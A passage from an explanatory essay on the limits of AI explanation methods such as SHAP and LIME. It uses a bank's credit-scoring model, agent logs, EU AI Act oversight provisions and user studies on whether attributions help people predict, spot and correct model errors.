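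### Refuting "never" and proving it

One exception refutes the claim "this system never uses district against an applicant". Ana's case is an exception, because changing only her district lowers her risk score. Once the supervisor has confirmed that the bank uses this model for real customers, the claim is false regardless of what other cases show.

Attributions can help find exceptions to a claim, but whether an attribution refutes the claim depends on the method. If a model ignores district, its exact interventional SHAP value for district is always 0. Any other value therefore shows that district changes the output for at least one combination of facts that SHAP tested. That combination may describe a person who could not exist, so the supervisor should still look for a realistic example. Observational SHAP can give a nonzero value to a feature that the model ignores, and sampling noise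 can make LIME do the same. A nonzero value from either method would not refute the bank's claim without a direct test.

Clean cases are much weaker evidence. However many the supervisor collects, the condition that triggers the behaviour may be too rare or too new to appear among them. They can support the more limited claim that the model seldom uses district against the kind of people who apply now, which is often worth knowing.

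To establish "never", she needs evidence that covers every possible input. For a small model she can compare every pair, and for a readable one she can inspect the formula. The bank could also withhold the applicant's district from the model. This proves that the model doesn't use that input, whatever else the network computes, but the model may still treat people from the district unequally by using a substitute, such as the branch where they applied.

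With claims about what a system can do, a single case can prove the claim rather than refute it. One successful break-in proves that an AI system can break into a computer network, but a hundred failures do not prove that it cannot. For both kinds of claim, the reassuring conclusion is harder to establish. A refutation also does not show under what conditions the claim fails. Ana's case proves that district matters for at least one applicant, but the supervisor has to vary the other facts in her application to find out that it matters only for people who use a broker.

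### Systems that act over many steps

So far, the system has received an application and returned a score. An AI agent may instead read the case file, search a database, write itself a note and then decide what to look up next. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, describe an agent's run as a sequence of states, actions and observations, in which success or failure depends on the whole sequence.

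Suppose the bank replaces its model with an agent. Early in the run, the agent looks up house prices in the applicant's district and writes in its notes, "Collateral is weak." Twenty steps later it writes, "Decline." An attribution for that word, computed over the text the agent used for its final step, might correctly point to the note about collateral. It would not show the district if the district was no longer in that text, even though the agent would not have written the note without it. To find the connection, the supervisor would have to trace the run backwards and work out why the agent took each step.

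An agent's actions also partly determine what it encounters next, so a small early difference can lead it into situations that nobody tested. Long runs give rare conditions more chances to occur. If a condition has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising at each step, independently of the other steps, about 5 per cent of 50-step runs will contain it.

Chaduvula and colleagues compared explanations of single predictions with explanations of whole agent runs. Attributions for a simple classifier of job advertisements were fairly stable when the researchers altered the text slightly, with a rank correlation of 0.86. They then collected logs of an agent attempting 50 customer-service tasks for an airline. Another language model read each log and marked whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools or keeping track of the state of the booking.

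The judge found that the agent had lost track of the state in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5 per cent of the runs where it lost track and 73.5 per cent of the others. The number of runs is small, and these percentages fit a total of 31 successful runs, while the paper's summary of the results counts 28. They also show only a correlation, since harder tasks might make the agent both lose track and fail.

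To include SHAP in the comparison, the researchers trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks and computed SHAP values for that model. The mark for losing track of the state was among the three most influential, but the values could not identify the step at which a particular run went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose such failures. The experiment supports this only weakly, because SHAP was applied to the simple model and not to the agent, and the model's input was six yes-or-no marks per run, with no information about individual steps.

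Their conceptual argument is stronger. They say an attribution for one step could be informative if it came with the actions the agent could have chosen and the state it was in, and if someone could connect the steps. They recommend storing each explanation with the relevant logs and with checks such as replaying the run. This would help the supervisor find the house-price search. The log would still describe only one run, so it could refute but not prove a claim about what the agent never does.

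### A theorem about complete explanations

If explanations of single cases are too narrow, one might hope for an explanation of everything a system does. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit on this. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the AI's output probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. For an input x, a correct answer y and a completely faithful explanation e of the AI's behaviour on x, they show that:

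−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2·log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability the AI gives to the correct answer, so the first term is small when the AI performs well. |e| is the length of the explanation in characters, and L is the largest number of bits needed to store a character. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that does not depend on the AI or the question.

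The reasoning resembles data compression. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities and use them to encode the correct answer in fewer bits. The explanation and the code together amount to a program that produces the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. If the shortest program is 10,000 bits and the AI's probabilities allow a code of 2,000 bits, the explanation must be at least about 8,000 bits long, or about 1,000 characters at eight bits each.

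When the correct answers are complex, an AI that performs well cannot have explanations that are both short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang advise giving up complete faithfulness, explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete.

The theorem has little bearing on the bank's model. The model outputs "accept" or "refuse", and a very short program can print either word, so the right-hand side is too small to require a long explanation. The limit is more serious for a system that writes long reports, but it still applies only to explanations that reproduce every output probability. A supervisor who asks about the applicant's district needs far less. "The model never receives the applicant's district" is a short sentence, and it can be true of a network of any complexity. Suzuki and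 Wang leave open what limits apply to partly faithful explanations.

### Two demands in the AI Act

European law requires both kinds of knowledge, in different provisions. Article 86 of the AI Act concerns single decisions. According to *EU AI Act Article 86* on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organization that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A good attribution could help the bank answer Ana if the bank also explained it in words she could understand.

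Article 14, by contrast, requires overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, so they need to know how it behaves beyond one decision. A bank could answer every request under Article 86 correctly and still leave its overseers unaware of the rule about brokers. Kästner and Crook consider a detailed understanding of the system's organization crucial for meeting Article 14, but the passages they quote describe what overseers must be able to do and do not specify that they need this understanding. For some systems, good test results and a clear statement of what the tests did not cover may be enough.

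The two articles also have different starting dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. As Kowalski (2026) notes in *AI Act*, Annex III covers access to essential services. This category includes creditworthiness checks.

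The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which on a plain reading has applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful, because the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until then. The Act will generally apply to systems already in use on that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that introduces its model before December 2027 and does not change the design may therefore owe Ana no explanation under Article 86, and its overseers may have no duty under Article 14 to learn about the brokers.

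## What people can predict and correct with attributions

An attribution gives the person overseeing a bank's model more control only if it lets her do something she couldn't do otherwise. She might use it to predict how the model will treat the next applicant, notice that it has scored the current one wrongly, or discover a fault that affects many applicants. If she finds a fault, she also has to choose a correction. An attribution that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another, so researchers have to test each use separately.

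### Predicting the model's next output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested how well 32 undergraduates could predict the outputs of two models. One model used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other classified film reviews as positive or negative. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The models were wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not do well just by knowing the right answers.

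LIME raised accuracy on the census model by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2 to 20 points. On the film reviews, the gain was 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

The census result is encouraging but uncertain. Hase and Bansal made ten such comparisons, of five methods on two models. If no method had any effect, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance of at least one result this strong. The 11-point gain also combines both tests. The counterfactual test is closer to a supervisor's need to know what the model would do if an applicant's circumstances were different. On that test, LIME's gain across both models was 5 points, with an interval from −5 to 16. Showing students a similar known case produced a gain of nearly 10 points.

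One film review shows that LIME can mislead people about how a model will respond to an edited input. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave each of the five words it selected a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so a student would reasonably expect small edits to leave the prediction unchanged. But replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" made the prediction negative.

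LIME's explanations may have been wrong about the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed this uncertainty by simulating the AI, so they knew the correct explanation. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines, which the AI sorted into two classes by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map highlighted the stretch that supposedly mattered. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 more lines.

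| Overlap of the highlight with the correct stretch | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People shown a highlight that was 70 per cent correct performed close to chance. Even with perfect highlights, only 23 of 51 participants got at least 80 per cent right, and many of the others stayed near chance. The heat map showed which areas the AI was using, but participants had to work out for themselves what feature in those areas it was responding to. Every group saw a heat map, so the experiment doesn't show how much a correct one helps compared with none.

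Researchers have also started to use such tests on language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the counterfactual test to compare attributions put into words with the reasons models give for their own answers.

### What people need to know already

Someone who can predict a model's output may still be unable to tell when that output is wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, explain why by distinguishing three things a person might understand:

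- The task boundary f gives the correct answer for every input. For the bank, this is whether an applicant would repay.
- The model boundary g gives the model's answer, which is whether it accepts her.
- The model error z is 1 wherever the two answers differ and 0 elsewhere.

LIME, SHAP and gradients compute an explanation E from the model g and the input X. Chen and colleagues prove that if people can't see the model's output, such an explanation can help them guess it. If they can see the output, the explanation cannot improve their judgement of the correct answer Y, or of whether the model is wrong, unless they bring some knowledge of the task. The reason is that E contains no information about the correct answer beyond what is already in the model:

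P(Y | X, g, E) = P(Y | X, g)

The proof assumes that the model's output is the best guess it can make. A person who knows nothing about the task can then do no better than accept that guess, with or without an explanation.

In one thought experiment, an alien who cannot read any human language has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sport. But the alien cannot know whether the association is right, so it cannot tell when the model has made a mistake.

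A loan officer can use what she knows about lending to question a risk score. If an attribution shows that an applicant's district raised the score, and she knows that district has nothing to do with repayment, she has a reason to doubt the score. Chen and colleagues call this an intuition about relevance. She can also use an intuition about mechanism, for instance that more debt should not make an applicant look safer. If the bank had labelled the columns "feature A" and "feature B", the same attribution would give her no reason for doubt.

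Readers' intuitions about which words should matter can be wrong. In a collection of genuine and fake reviews of Chicago hotels, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The word was a useful clue because people who invent a review tend to leave out more specific details, such as the street or neighbourhood. Most readers would dismiss the word as irrelevant, and those who trusted that intuition would have rejected some correct predictions.

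The framework also shows that when people can recognise the right answer themselves, as with a photograph of a dog, they can spot a wrong output without an explanation. A loan officer can't know at the time of the decision whether the applicant will repay, so she needs more help, but she also has less knowledge with which to judge the explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about past errors, for example that the model was right 90 per cent of the time when "Chicago" was an important feature. This would help even someone with no intuitions about hotel reviews.

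### Spotting wrong outputs

Doctors should be well placed to use explanations because they have relevant knowledge. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For six of the patients, the clinicians also saw a model's predictions, and about half of them, chosen at random, also saw heat maps over the X-rays.

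Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from deliberately biased ones. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood such a map had good reason to ignore the prediction.

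The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The benefit of the maps was about 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may have helped, but even a 7.2-point benefit would have restored less than two-thirds of the lost accuracy. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. They knew that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, but they may not have realised that the map showed a model relying on it.

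More recent studies have found small average gains. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists did better on average with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone, although 20 of them did worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, including one in which saliency maps slightly improved the average accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons, but 31 per cent of the changes the maps prompted were wrong.

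| Participants | No AI | AI predictions | AI predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 clinicians, accurate model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| The same clinicians, biased models | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 76 dermatologists | not reported here | 79.9% | 82.7% |

The explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by about 1 to 3 points in every row. Their accuracy differed by 14 points between an accurate model and a biased one, so it depended far more on the quality of the model than on the explanations.

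A study can also overstate the value of explanations by leaving out the model's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but all the AI advice in the experiment was correct, so anything that made participants agree with it more often would have improved their results. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosed genetic conditions from facial photographs. They found the AI support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses.

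Ud Din and colleagues' review also found that attributions improved clinicians' opinions of a system more clearly than their decisions. Explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts did better in several studies. The review did not pool the results into a single estimate, and it describes the evidence as methodologically fragile.

### Confidence without accuracy

An explanation that makes people more confident but no more accurate can reduce control, because they stop checking outputs they would otherwise have questioned. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) calls this an illusion of understanding and gives the example of a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation fits her existing beliefs, even though the model works differently. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, warns that people are very good at inventing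 reasons why almost any combination of features should matter.

Chen and colleagues directly tested the effect of a plausible explanation. Participants used a person's age and education to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000. They also saw an AI prediction and a highlight on the feature that had supposedly mattered most to the prediction. The researchers invented both, so they could change the highlight and keep the prediction the same.

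Seventy participants expected income to rise with both education and age, and education to matter more. Of these, 91 per cent agreed with an unsurprising prediction when the highlight was on education, compared with 84 per cent when it was on age. The more plausible explanation raised agreement by 7 points, although it provided no evidence that the prediction was right. When the prediction was surprising, only 22 to 25 per cent agreed, whichever feature the researchers highlighted. In this experiment, a plausible explanation made people more willing to accept predictions that fit their beliefs, but it hardly ever persuaded them to change their minds.

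A second group saw the same profiles with the features renamed "A" and "B". They agreed with the AI 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people who saw the real names. People who could not judge the explanation mostly went along with the prediction. The profiles were fictional and had no correct answers, so the experiment measured how often people deferred to the AI, not how often they were wrong.

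People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate explanations from 1 to 7. For the census model, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and 5.3 points, so a higher rating did not reliably indicate a more useful explanation. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 37 per cent of the people shown the least accurate heat maps said they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they did barely better than guessing. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct. A bank that asks its staff whether they find SHAP helpful will therefore learn little about whether they can predict what the model will do.

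*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of them, the researchers varied whether the advice was right, and explanations helped clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice. But 3 of the 11 also found over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

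The kind of explanation may also matter. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading experiment in which a confident but mistaken AI misled people more often when its advice came with similar examples than when it came with feature-based explanations. This seems to conflict with the medical studies that favour examples, and suggests that a bank should test explanations on its own staff and decisions.

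### Spotting a flawed model

A supervisor who misses one wrong score might still notice a fault that affects many scores. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Participants first saw ten predictions without explanations, including a husky in snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky. More than a third trusted the classifier, and slightly less than half mentioned snow as something it might be using.

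They then saw the explanations, which highlighted the snow, and their trust dropped substantially. The framework of Chen and colleagues predicts success in this kind of case, because everyone knew that snow is not part of a wolf and the examples included photographs in which the fault had caused a mistake. The study was small and had no comparison group that looked at the predictions again without explanations, so some of the drop may have come from reconsidering the question.

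Adebayo and colleagues studied 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal. The researchers warned one group about possible signals but not the other.

People who saw only predictions gave the flawed classifiers a median rating of 4, and people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave them a median of 3, whether or not they had received the warning. The median for sound classifiers was 4 with or without the maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps did not lead people to reject flawed models, which is fair, because 3 is the middle of the scale. But a supervisor who hesitates may investigate, which is better than approving the model.

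The only participants who clearly rejected the flawed classifiers, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used a different method, TCAV. It measures how strongly a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the model's output. These participants knew from the warning what to look for and could use TCAV to test for it.

### Finding a bug and choosing a correction

Developers are in a better position than most users because they often know the right answers for their test cases. Learning how the model reaches its outputs can then be enough for them to see where it goes wrong. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason explanations succeed in debugging. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who are strong critics of post-hoc explanations, argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers should verify outputs instead of using such explanations to build users' trust, but they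 agree that the tools are useful for debugging.

When an attribution for the wolf classifier highlights snow, the developer has something to test. She can paste snow behind other huskies and count how many the classifier then labels as wolves, much as researchers do to confirm a planted flaw. She can also check new photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed the fault on 60 further images, where the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. Without the attribution, a developer might have tested the animal's ears or fur and never thought of the background.

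To correct the classifier, she could add photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass, retrain it and repeat the test. If changing the background no longer changes the answer, she has good evidence that the correction worked, at least for backgrounds like those she tried.

Finding the right correction is often difficult. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that an explanation can describe a model accurately without showing how to change it. Developers can relabel data, retrain the model or add processing steps before and after it, but unless they hard-code rules, they have no guarantee that any of these changes will work.

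There is less experimental evidence on whether people can correct a model with attributions than on whether they can predict it. Chen and colleagues examined 32 studies with participants, and the measures they describe concern whether people can find the right answer, predict the model or recognise its errors. In the exercise closest to a repair, Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants to use LIME explanations to choose features to remove. To show that explanations lead to better corrections, researchers would have to retrain the models and compare them with models corrected by people who saw no explanations.

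At the bank, the supervisor could use the "what if" questions that CREST recommends to get from Ana's attribution to the rule about district and brokers. She would then know the fault, but she couldn't tell from the attribution whether to delete district, collect more data on broker applications or overrule the model whenever a broker is involved. If she deletes district and retrains, SHAP will no longer list it, even if the new model relies on a substitute. To rule out a substitute, she has to compare the new scores of similar applicants from inside and outside the district, including some who used a broker.
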